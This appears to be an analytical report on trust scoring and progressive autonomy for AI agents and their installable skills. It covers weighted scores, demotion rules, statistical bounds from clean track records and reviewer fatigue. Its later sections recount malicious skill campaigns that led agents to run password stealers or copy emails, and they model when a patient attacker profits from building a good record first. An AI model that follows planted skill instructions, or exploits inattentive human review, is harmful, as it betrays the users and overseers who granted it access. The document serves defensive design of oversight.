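*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) also rates agents. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical internet standards, and is not an adopted standard. Its five scores, each from 0 to 1, measure whether the agent's confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right times, whether it finishes tasks, how rarely it has to reverse its own actions, and whether it adapts after a refusal.

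The system recommends more authority only if all five scores meet their thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the change, and the operator can't turn this step off. These conditions are sensible, but the scores mostly describe how well the agent works within its rules. For example, a bill-paying agent that pays a forged invoice could get credit for finishing the task.

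### Averages and separate floors

A weighted average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose an agent under the AWS weights scores 80 for safety and 100 for everything else:

0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 96

That is exactly the score needed for full access. With a safety score of zero, the total would still be 80, enough for T3, where an agent can execute and modify. A weighted average lets perfect efficiency partly compensate for misused credentials, and it shouldn't.

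AWS deals with this by giving safety its own floor, and an agent that falls below it moves down regardless of its total. The pattern doesn't give a value for the floor, though the value matters a great deal. With a floor of 75, the agent in the example would still reach T4. The floor could reasonably be lower for reading supplier bills than for sending payments, so a single floor for the whole agent is probably not enough.

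In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) rates each version of a skill with a weighted average but sets no separate minimum. The weights are 0.3 for the publisher's identity and signature (provenance), 0.3 for the result of a code analysis, 0.2 for community use and 0.2 for the history of security problems. A score below 0.25 puts the skill at L0 ("unsigned"). L1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, L2 ("community verified") at 0.50 and L3 ("formally verified") at 0.75. If the skill depends on other skills, Bhardwaj multiplies its score by the score of the least trusted dependency.

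A skill scores zero on code analysis if the analysis finds critical violations, but perfect scores on everything else still give it a total of 0.70. That places it at L2, although Bhardwaj describes L2 skills as passing basic behavioural analysis. A new skill can also reach L3 immediately, without any users. If an empty history counts as a clean one, a signed skill with a clean analysis scores 0.80, which is enough for that level.

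Bhardwaj tested the trust score on ten invented scenarios over 20 time steps. The scores never fell when all the new evidence was positive, but the formula guarantees this. The test didn't measure whether skills at L3 were safer than skills at L1.

*FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a better rule, used in a system that answers questions about companies' financial filings and revises its own skills. A new or revised skill must improve accuracy on the questions it targets. However large that improvement, the skill must not turn any correct answer in a protected set of tests into a wrong one. For a bill-paying skill, the protected set could contain forged invoices, reminders that look like new bills, and amounts with decimal commas.

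Xiong and Zhang make a similar argument from their study of ClawHub. A skill with complete metadata hasn't necessarily been reviewed, and scanners can agree and still be wrong, so a single trust score hides distinctions that a reviewer needs. An average is fine for a dashboard, but a skill should have to meet a separate minimum on each criterion before it gets access to a sensitive API.

### Moving down

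AWS promotes an agent to T4 at 96 and demotes it at 91. This gap, called hysteresis, stops an agent whose score varies between 92 and 95 from moving back and forth between tiers. Without it, the household might have to approve payments on Monday, not on Tuesday, and again on Wednesday, and people would probably start ignoring the notices.

The schemes demote agents for different reasons. AWS does so immediately if safety falls below its minimum or the system detects an injected instruction. The Cloud Security Alliance demotes an agent at its Principal level after any significant incident. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, describes demotion when failures in one category of incident exceed a threshold, and a review when people repeatedly override the agent. The coding framework *Soei* (2026) demotes an agent when a model upgrade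 worsens a measured result, even if the agent's task hasn't changed.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule for promoting and demoting agents. It calculates a readiness score from trust, stability and risk, and divides the scores into six bands, one for each level. An agent moves up one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current band. It moves down immediately if its score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings.

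The rule was tested on 100 simulated histories in which the agent's condition worsened for 20 intervals and then recovered. When the decline was sudden, the rule cut access at once. A symmetric rule, which needed three readings to move in either direction, took two intervals longer. The faster rule also began restoring access about 11 intervals after recovery, instead of 17.

The results were much worse when the same decline happened gradually. Access then stayed too high for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, against about ten for the symmetric rule. This happened because only a sudden drop could trigger demotion, so a score could sink from excellent to terrible in small steps without any loss of access. A bill-paying skill could decline this way if it got slightly worse each time a supplier redesigned its invoices. Adding a minimum score for each level, as AWS does, would close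 this gap.

Sato's draft lets operators automate reductions in an agent's authority when the recommendation is only advisory, but requires a person's approval when it is more urgent. This seems backwards for payments, where an agent could empty an account while the account's owner is asleep. Urgent demotions should take effect without a person's approval, though promotions should still require it.

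Time can also lower a score. Bhardwaj's score halves about every 69 days after the skill's last update, which would penalise a simple, working skill that needs no changes. Sato's scores drift towards a neutral 0.5 when the agent is inactive, with half-lives of 30 to 60 days. Counting from last use makes more sense for a skill that needs no updates, though a skill used only once a year, such as to pay an insurance premium, would never keep a high score.

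Demotion must also apply to actions already queued. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is queued when new evidence lowers its trading limit. Each authorisation carries a version number that changes whenever the agent's authority does. The order has the old number, so the system rejects it before it reaches the broker. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. The household needs the same protection if on Monday the skill schedules a payment for Friday, then loses its access on Wednesday.

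### What the rating belongs to

| Scheme | What it rates | Who approves a promotion | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Skill | Not specified | None |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Skill | A person | None |
| Weber and Taneja | An agent's skill at one kind of task | A person | Small pilot of quality monitoring, not of promotion |
| Bhardwaj | Version of a skill | Nobody, the score sets the level | Ten invented scenarios |
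| AWS | Agent | Nobody mentioned | No results published |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agent | Two to four people or groups, depending on the level | One anecdote and an 11-day technical run |
| Sato | Agent | A person | Worked example with made-up values |
| Shihab and colleagues | Agent | Nobody, the rule sets the level | 100 simulated histories |

Rating the agent is convenient for a company that builds its own agents and controls what they load, but it works badly for an agent that installs skills from a hub. If the agent has earned T4 by sorting email, a newly installed payment skill would inherit full access. Larsen and Moghaddam write that "trust attaches to skills, not to agents". In their example, a sales agent can assess potential customers without supervision but may only draft contract negotiations.

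The agent still matters, because a carefully written skill can fail when a weaker model follows its instructions. AWS has a rule that when agents delegate work to each other, an action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. A platform could extend this rule to skills, so that an action gets the lower of the skill's access level and the agent's.

A publisher's rating is most useful for demoting skills. Jiang and colleagues report that a single account was responsible for 677 of the malicious packages in the ClawHavoc campaign. Once a hub has confirmed that one of them is malicious, it has good reason to suspend the other 676. The rating is much less useful for promotion, since a publisher's excellent calendar skill is little evidence that its payment skill reads invoices correctly.

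Even a rating for the skill can be too broad. Badhe and colleagues point out that an updated version inherits the trust earlier versions earned, although its code may be new. Rating each version avoids this but requires some re-examination after every update.

The rating should also be specific to an API. The bill-paying skill might have read 200 bills correctly and never sent a payment. That record could justify unsupervised access to bills, but it isn't evidence that the skill can be trusted with a bank login. Sato recommends separate records for different domains, and Soei grants autonomy for each class of task. Shajari treats authority as a set of separate limits that can move in different directions. For example, the household could let the skill pay a new supplier while lowering the maximum payment, which would be neither clearly an increase in access nor clearly a decrease.

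The best unit for a track record is therefore one version of a skill used with one API, with a note of the agent and model that ran it. This produces many small records, each of which takes longer to fill. Hubs may find that frustrating, but combining email searches and bank transfers would make a record larger without making it more informative.

### When reviewers stop looking

Several of these schemes treat a lack of human corrections as a sign of competence, but it may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. A person who has reviewed 50 correct electricity bills is likely to approve the next one without opening it.

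There is good evidence that people miss errors even when they are trying to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents working on software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with serious effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

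Neither work covered payments, and a wrong amount on a bill may be easier to spot than a bug in a program. But both give reason not to treat the reviewer's confidence, or the fact that a review took place, as evidence for promotion.

Some scoring rules make the problem of careless approval worse. AWS caps an agent's safety score according to how often operators reject its proposals, so a 30% rejection rate limits the score to 70. An operator who approves everything removes the cap. If a person approves an agent's request for help in under 30 seconds, Sato treats the request as trivial and marks the agent down slightly. But the agent may have been right to ask, and the person may not have read the question.

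Weber and Taneja acknowledge the objection and recommend "periodic seeded checks", which means planting errors in the drafts the reviewer sees and counting how many the reviewer catches. Suppose the household's reviewer corrects 5% of real drafts but catches only half of the planted errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the true error rate is around 10%, so the skill that appeared to qualify for promotion is at the limit for demotion.

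This is the right response, though Weber and Taneja haven't tested the method and don't say how often to plant errors or what catch rate is acceptable. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A bill for €1 million would mostly test whether the reviewer is paying any attention. To test whether the reviewer checks the payee, the planted error could be a familiar supplier's bill with two digits of the account number changed. AWS also plants test cases, but it uses them to test the agent, so they don't solve this problem.

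Asking for fewer approvals should also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare a system that asks for five approvals a day with one that asks for 500, and a tired reviewer of the second system will probably approve a malicious action. For the household, an agent that asks about all six API calls for each of ten bills interrupts the user 60 times a month. An agent that asks only before sending the payment, and shows the payee, the amount and the original bill together, interrupts them ten times. The agent's maker could then plant an occasional false bill among those ten, as long as approving it sends no money.

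## How much a clean track record proves

If the household's reviewer catches every error and the bill-paying skill has handled 50 bills without one, the household can be 95% confident that the skill fails on fewer than 5.8% of bills, or about one in 17. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with the same confidence takes 299 clean bills, or about two and a half years at ten bills a month.

### The bound for a record without failures

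Let p be the chance that the skill fails on any one use. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. A skill with a high p rarely has a long clean run, so a long clean run is evidence against a high p. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 uses, this is close to 3/n.

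Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the formula to ten clean approvals, which they describe as a common rule for agents, and get 25.9%. They warn that this is the highest failure rate that ten clean uses can't rule out, not the chance that the eleventh action will fail. A skill that never fails would have the same record.

The formula assumes that uses are independent, that the skill and its model stay the same, that future bills resemble past ones, and that somebody notices every failure. A household's bills don't fully meet any of these conditions, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives. The bound is meaningless if the publisher is deliberately behaving well until an attack becomes worthwhile.

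### Thresholds that people use or propose

Auto-Skill, a tool that turns outside skills into trusted local ones, requires only five uses. Five clean uses leave failure rates of up to 45% possible. The tool also accepts a success rate of 80%, so a skill can pass with one failure in five uses, which leaves failure rates of up to 66% possible. These criteria would be reckless for a skill with access to a bank account. They may be good enough for the tool's own example, a skill with advice on testing web software, where a failure might waste a few minutes of a programmer's time.

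Sato's minimum of 20 sessions gives a bound of 13.9% if all are clean. In AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, part of a control system for agents that manage computing clusters, an agent can act without human approval after 50 executions. If all 50 are clean, the bound is 5.8%, as it is for the 50-action window in the AWS pattern. But AIP accepts 92% accuracy over the last 50 graded requests, which allows four errors, and four errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of 17%.

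In Sato's example, an agent with a proven record has completed 200 successful sessions, which lowers the bound to 1.5%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 299 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

### From failure rates to money

A failure rate is of little use in judging a payment skill without the cost of each failure. The table uses assumed costs of €10 for a late fee and €500 for a payment that goes to the wrong account and is never recovered.

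| Clean uses | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures per 100,000 payments at that rate | Loss at €10 each | Loss at €500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45,000 | €450,000 | €22.5 million |
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 | €139,000 | €7.0 million |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 | €58,000 | €2.9 million |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 | €15,000 | €750,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 | €10,000 | €500,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 | €1,000 | €50,000 |

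These are the largest losses consistent with the record, and a good skill will do much better. For a household with 120 bills a year, the row for 200 clean uses corresponds to 1.8 failures a year, which would cost €18 in late fees or €900 in lost payments.

The threshold should therefore depend on how much a failure costs. Suppose the household accepts an average loss of 50 cents per payment. If each failure costs €10, it can accept a failure rate of 5%, and 59 clean payments are enough. If each failure costs €500, the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and the skill needs 2,995 clean payments, which would take this household 25 years. Limiting the damage is often much easier than collecting that much evidence. For example, a limit of €50 per payment brings the requirement back to 299 clean payments.

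Taneja and Weber propose thresholds of this kind for agents that work on computers. An agent would need 29 clean runs to edit documentation unsupervised, 59 to run ordinary commands and 149 to change business software. Thirteen of their 33 kinds of action never qualify, including access to credentials, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". Excluding these actions is a policy choice, since the formula gives a number for any tolerance above zero. The choice is sensible for credentials because the user may never hear about a leak. The separate thresholds are so far only a proposal, as the software that Taneja and Weber released applies a single threshold to every action that can qualify.

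The 95% confidence level is also a convention, and testers can instead base the threshold on how serious a wrong approval would be. Kaur starts from how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay approval unnecessarily. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and the tester initially considers both equally likely. If wrongly approving the worse system is twice as bad as an unnecessary delay, 138 clean trials justify approval. If it is 100 times as bad, the tester needs 915.

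A low failure rate per payment can also add up to a high risk over time. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unsupervised actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. A household that wants a year without a lost payment has to set its threshold for all 120 of the year's payments together.

### What one failure changes

To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a skill needs 299 uses with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. With one failure, the household therefore needs another 174 payments, which takes nearly a year and a half. The number also rises with each failure at looser standards. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying the control software of a simulated robot, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

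The gate should set the number of permitted failures in advance, because a skill that can start over after every failure has more chances to pass by luck.

A clean run can hide earlier failures in Taneja and Weber's system, which sets the count back to zero whenever a person rejects an action. The reset discards the failures, and any skill that usually succeeds will eventually have a long enough run. By their formula, a skill that fails once in 20 uses takes 392 reviewed actions on average to reach 59 clean ones in a row. By then it will have failed about 20 times. Taneja and Weber mention a calculation that would keep the failures on record, but they prefer a simple count that an auditor can replay.

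Luck matters even more for a hub that assesses many skills. If 1,000 skills each fail once in 20 uses on average, about 48 will get through their first 59 uses without a failure.

After a publisher fixes a bug, the more cautious course is to keep both the failure and the earlier successes on the record, even if the publisher asks for the failure to be removed, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. The fix may not have worked, and it may have introduced a new fault (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

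### Starting from a prior belief

The calculation so far uses only the skill's track record. Bayesian statistics can also include what else the household knows about the skill, as a prior belief that is updated with each result. A beta distribution can express a belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b, which give an expected rate of a/(a + b). Each failure adds one to a, and each clean use adds one to b.

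A household that considers every failure rate equally likely starts with a = 1 and b = 1. After 50 clean bills, b is 51 and the expected failure rate is 1/52, or 1.9%. Suppose similar skills from careful publishers have failed on about one bill in 100. The household could reasonably start with a = 1 and b = 99. After the same 50 bills, the expected rate is 1/150, or 0.7%, and the 95% upper limit is 2.0% instead of 5.7%. If the next bill goes wrong, the expected rate roughly doubles, to 2/151.

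The favourable prior has the same effect as 98 extra clean bills, so whoever uses it should have to justify it. Records of similar skills or a good audit could justify it, but a polished description from an unknown account could not.

Salako and Muhammad use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the probability that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and the method finds the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs.

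The difference can be large. In one of their examples, the software must have a 99% chance of completing its next 46 uses without a failure. If every failure rate is treated as equally likely at the start, it needs 4,602 clean uses to meet that requirement. One failure raises the total to 9,229 uses, and two raise it to 13,855. The conservative method requires about 39,000 to 47,000 uses even without a failure, although the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with the same starting assumption. The gap comes from details of the prior that the assessor did not specify. With some sets of beliefs, no amount of clean use can make up for a single failure.

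### Failure rates too low to test

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, which were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect only a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a household that has had 200 clean payments has about even odds of getting through the next 200.

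Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

Most payments need far less reliability than that. Three hundred households pay about 3,000 bills a month, so a popular skill could quickly build up enough clean uses to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. But the argument does apply to rare disasters, such as a fault that sends every stored password to a stranger. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean uses.

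One reply is that nobody has to prove a lifetime of safety on the first day. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new type of aircraft initially needs only enough evidence to cover six months of operation with a small fleet. Clean operation during that time supports a longer period with more aircraft. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which conservative Bayesian limits determine how far each stage may go.

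If every failure rate is considered equally likely at the start, a household's bill-paying skill that has made 50 clean payments has an 84% chance of making the next ten without a failure, but only a 30% chance of doing so for the next 120. That record might justify one more month of low-value payments, after which the household can review the record again.

The aviation argument also relies on a prior probability that the software contains no faults at all, and this part is harder to transfer. A short script that compares an account number with a stored one could plausibly be free of faults. That is hard to believe of a language model that reads invoices, since it may give different answers for the same bill. The strongest claims will therefore probably be about the simple checks around the model.

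Conservative Bayesian methods show how much of a claim rests on the track record and how much on beliefs from other sources, but they don't refute the old argument. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic message after 20 years, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit. How much an assessor can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

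### What to count

The n in the formula should count completed sensitive tasks, not installs, stars or days on a hub. For payments, the natural unit is one bill. The six API calls needed to pay it aren't independent trials, since a misread account number affects every later step. Kaur makes the same point about security testing. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.

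The number of different users matters as well. A household gets nearly the same electricity bill every month, so its twelfth success adds less information than its first. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ measures how similar results within a group are. Take 300 clean payments and an illustrative ρ of 0.1:

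| Users | Payments per user | Roughly equivalent independent payments |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 30 | 10 | 158 |
| 3 | 100 | 28 |

Kaur warns that putting these adjusted numbers into the formula for the bound gives only an approximation, but the direction of the adjustment is clear. Using different accounts may not be enough either. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot trials can share a setup or an operator, and a hundred households can similarly all use the same bank and electricity company.

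A hub should publish the number of failures and the total number of uses, not just a failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures if the total and the rounding are unknown. A household could better judge a skill from a record such as "0 failures in 312 payments by 85 users".

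The record should also show what the skill drafted before a person changed it. If the reviewer corrects three payees and the log records only the final payments, the log shows the combined performance of the skill and the reviewer. Taneja and Weber admit that their own record has a related weakness, because it measures how often the skill fails under review, while the user needs to know how often it would fail without review. They know of no way to work that out from the record alone.

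### Failures that nobody notices

If people notice only half of a skill's failures, 299 uses without a known failure rule out a failure rate of 2%, not 1%. If they notice one in ten, the same record rules out only a rate of 10%. If a skill secretly copies emails, the chance of noticing may be close to zero, and then even a million clean uses are almost no evidence that the skill keeps data confidential.

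Payments are easier to check because suppliers complain when they aren't paid, but the complaint may take weeks to arrive. A payment should therefore count as clean only after the supplier's next statement confirms it. Double payments need a separate check because a supplier may leave the extra money on the account.

More testing doesn't reveal errors that the grader misses. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so testing was increasingly limited by whether testers could trust the system that marked each result as right or wrong. A language model that grades another model's payments could miss the same errors the other model missed.

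AIP relies on people to grade requests and leaves a request out of the accuracy figure if nobody grades it within seven days. This is fair to the agent when a reviewer is on holiday. But if reviewers tend to skip the difficult cases, the figure will be too high.

The log's level of detail matters too. Salako and Muhammad's work on self-driving cars shows that recording failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They recommend recording the software version, the conditions, the input and the correct answer for every decision. A household's log should at least distinguish a missed bill from a payment to the wrong account, because the second could cost 50 times as much.

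### A new model under an old record

A skill's files can stay the same while the company behind the agent replaces the model that reads them. The skill's track record then covers only its use with the old model. AIP's documentation gives an invented example in which a model update lowers an agent's accuracy over its last 50 graded requests from 93% to 82%. Its all-time accuracy is still 91%, so a user who saw only that number would miss the decline.

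The old record keeps some value if the new model is similar. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how far a self-driving car's clean record in one setting can support a safety claim in another. In its example, the car has completed 200 clean scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to about 90%, and further old evidence adds very little. The calculation assumes that the relationship between the two settings is known, but a household is unlikely to know how two versions of a model are related.

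Averaging only recent results helps, but the average changes slowly when there are few bills. At ten bills a month, it takes five months to collect 50 results from the new model. On the day the model changes, the household should go back to approving each payment, without waiting for the average to fall.

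## Track records built in order to be abused

A publisher who plans to steal from users of a bill-paying skill has good reason to make it pay the first 300 bills correctly. If failures happened by chance, 300 correct payments would be good evidence that the failure rate was below 1%. But they don't help predict a planned theft, which happens when the publisher decides that enough people have connected their bank accounts.

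Until then, a patient thief's skill behaves like an honest one, so clean bills are no evidence against a thief, however many there are.

Skills with clean track records can even be more likely to be malicious than skills in general. The antivirus company ESET classed more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as directly malicious, or about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Suppose all of these belonged to patient thieves who had copied software that never fails, while honest skills fail on one bill in 200. Only 22% of the honest skills would get through 300 bills without a failure, but all of the thieves' skills would. Thieves would then own 1.5% of the skills with clean records, compared with 0.3% of all skills.

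Most malicious skills are probably less patient than this, but several publishers have behaved well first and attacked later.

### Three publishers who turned

On 2 July 2026, somebody copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a lookalike GitHub account. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which appeared unchanged on the hub skills.sh three days later. On 11 July, the publisher added instructions that led agents to run password-stealing software. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives these dates and reports that the hub showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills that day. By 2 August, it showed more than 1.7 million for the whole family.

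The hub's counters record installs without identifying unique users, and the total combines installs of several skills that refer to one another. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the campaign harmed.

The skills were clean for only six days, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* says, "The trick was patience". About 97% of the installs came after the count on 11 July. The clean period seems to have mattered mainly because it helped the skills onto the hub's trending list, where they ranked eighth on the day they turned malicious.

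Zenity Labs found the campaign on 1 August, when it ran a large batch of skills in an isolated environment. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the campaign's skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, also describes a malicious skill that went undetected for several months and collected more than 250,000 installs (Zenity, 2026).

The postmark-mcp server had an even shorter clean period. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, and its publisher put it on npm, a public registry of software packages. Koi reported that 15 versions worked perfectly before version 1.0.16 began copying every email to an outside address. Koi also warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious, but this one was legitimate for two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp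 Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious one to 17 September.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. The publisher then deleted the package, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed. The package had been downloaded 1,643 times. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is a guess that assumes 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The package impersonated Postmark, which said it had no involvement.

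Browser extensions are a better example of a long wait. In December 2025, Koi described five extensions, three of them from 2018 or 2019, that had worked normally for years. Some had "Featured" and "Verified" badges. In mid-2024, when they had more than 300,000 installs, an update gave the publisher control over users' browsers. Koi calls the publisher ShadyPanda and treats the clean years as preparation. The publisher could instead have changed its plans in 2024, and users would have seen the same record either way.

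The widely reported total of 4.3 million victims includes about four million users of five other extensions, which Koi describes as a separate spyware operation. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Google have since confirmed that the extensions are gone from their stores.

| Case | Clean period | Installs around the time it turned | Time until removal |
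|---|---|---|---|
| Copied Paperclip skills | 6 days | 46,600, including repeat installs | 22 days |
| postmark-mcp | 2 days | At most 1,643 | About 8 days |
| Five browser extensions | Years, about five for the best known | More than 300,000 | More than a year |

Security companies found all three by examining the software or its behaviour. Requiring two weeks of clean use would have delayed the first two publishers, but they could have waited longer. It would have made no difference to the third.

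### When an attack pays

A publisher who cares only about money will attack when

N × g × (1 − s) > F + D

N is the number of installs the publisher can exploit, including any that arrive between the attack and the skill's removal. The average gain per install is g, and s is the share of that gain that somebody stops in time. F is the future honest income the publisher gives up, and D is any deposit the hub keeps.

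Suppose a thief tries to take €50 from each user of the bill-paying skill, and banks or users stop half of it, leaving the thief €25 per install. An honest publisher would expect to earn €5 per install over the skill's remaining life. The hub holds a deposit of €10,000.

| Installs | Gain from an attack | Honest income plus deposit | Result of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €2,500 | €10,500 | Loses €8,000 |
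| 500 | €12,500 | €12,500 | Breaks even |
| 1,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 | Gains €10,000 |
| 10,000 | €250,000 | €60,000 | Gains €190,000 |

These amounts are invented. Real ones are hard to find, and the reports on the three campaigns don't estimate what the publishers earned. Most people wouldn't steal even if it paid, while a spy might attack at a loss. But the table shows why a higher install threshold is a poor defence against theft. If the hub requires 100 installs before a skill can access bank accounts, a publisher who has just qualified would lose money by attacking, but if it requires 1,000, every publisher who qualifies has enough users to make an attack profitable.

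The publisher could also have waited for 1,000 installs under the lower threshold, so the higher one doesn't create the opportunity. The higher threshold deters a planned attack only if attracting each extra user costs more than the publisher can gain from that user. That might be true of a skill that takes months to develop, but copying somebody else's skill takes almost no work.

Reducing the gain per install works better, because it helps however many installs the skill has. In this example, the publisher earns at least as much by staying honest, even without the deposit, if it can steal no more than €10 from each user or if somebody stops at least 90% of the theft.

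### Starting again under a new name

The condition assumes that a publisher who attacks gives up all future income from honest work. On an open hub, the publisher can often create another account and start again. If rebuilding a reputation costs €200, the publisher of a skill with 1,000 installs risks only that €200 and the deposit, not the €5,000 of future income.

Attackers can easily get new names. Koi links ShadyPanda to 145 extensions that appeared under two other publisher names in 2023. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious code repositories in a single operation that used lookalike developer profiles. More than 800 of them were disguised as skills or MCP servers.

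*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when people can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. In its model, strangers meet in pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. They get one point each if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other loses one.

When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheats, so everybody cooperates apart from occasional mistakes. When new names are free, a cheat can return under a new one and look like an innocent newcomer. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. Players with good names then want to keep them, because they would have to go through this again under a new name.

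Honest newcomers bear most of the loss that the dues cause. If 10% of players leave in each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is about 5% lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

Skills are a harder case than the model, in which a cheat gains only one extra point at a time. A malicious publisher can rob every user at once, so the dues would have to be as large as the whole theft. A delay that costs each newcomer €200 won't deter anyone who expects to gain €20,000. And if one new publisher in 300 is malicious, the delay costs honest newcomers almost €60,000 in total for each malicious one.

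Earned access is a form of dues for newcomers. Friedman and Resnick consider schemes that start newcomers at low stakes less efficient than dues that benefit established players, but they are comparing incentives to keep a good name. For payments, low stakes also limit the loss when a publisher doesn't care about its name.

### Identity checks

If a hub verifies each publisher's legal identity, a ban is harder to escape and victims have somebody to sue. This increases the expected cost of an attack. Suppose a publisher with 1,000 installs expects a 10% chance of paying €50,000 in damages and fines. That adds €5,000 to the right side of the condition, but the attack in the table would still earn a profit of €5,000.

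Being identifiable may not have deterred the publisher of postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the publisher was a software engineer who used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects. The Hacker News counted 31 other packages from the same npm account. Because npm may not have checked the name, the case is weak evidence about verified identity, but it is better evidence that a skill shouldn't get access to email on the strength of a real-looking profile.

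Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to limit fresh starts without publishing anyone's name. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them a single pseudonym for each community. Encryption prevents even the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. A banned publisher can't get another pseudonym in the same community without using someone else's identity.

This would suit a hub for harmless skills, where some publishers have good reasons to stay anonymous. It's less suitable for payments, because victims still couldn't find the thief. A hub's operator should know the legal identity of anyone whose skill can send money, even if users don't see the name.

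Bans also work better if hubs share them. On 13 July, the publisher of the copied Paperclip skills put a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and somebody reported it in under two hours. The publisher added a second package a week later, which was discovered in less than an hour. The skills sent stolen data to the same web domain as the packages, but they stayed on skills.sh until August. A shared warning on 13 July could have helped the hub find the skills 19 days before Zenity Labs did.

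### Deposits and insurance

A deposit has to grow with the number of users. In the example, an attack gains €20 more per install than honest work does, so the hub would need to hold €20,000 for 1,000 installs and €200,000 for 10,000. A fixed deposit of €10,000 would cover only the first 500 installs.

Deposits of this size would drive away many honest publishers. At 5% interest, tying up €20,000 costs €1,000 a year, so after five years it would use up the €5,000 the skill is expected to earn. Friedman and Resnick identify a similar problem with entry fees. In their example, a wealthy player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. A fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats therefore excludes poor players who would have been honest.

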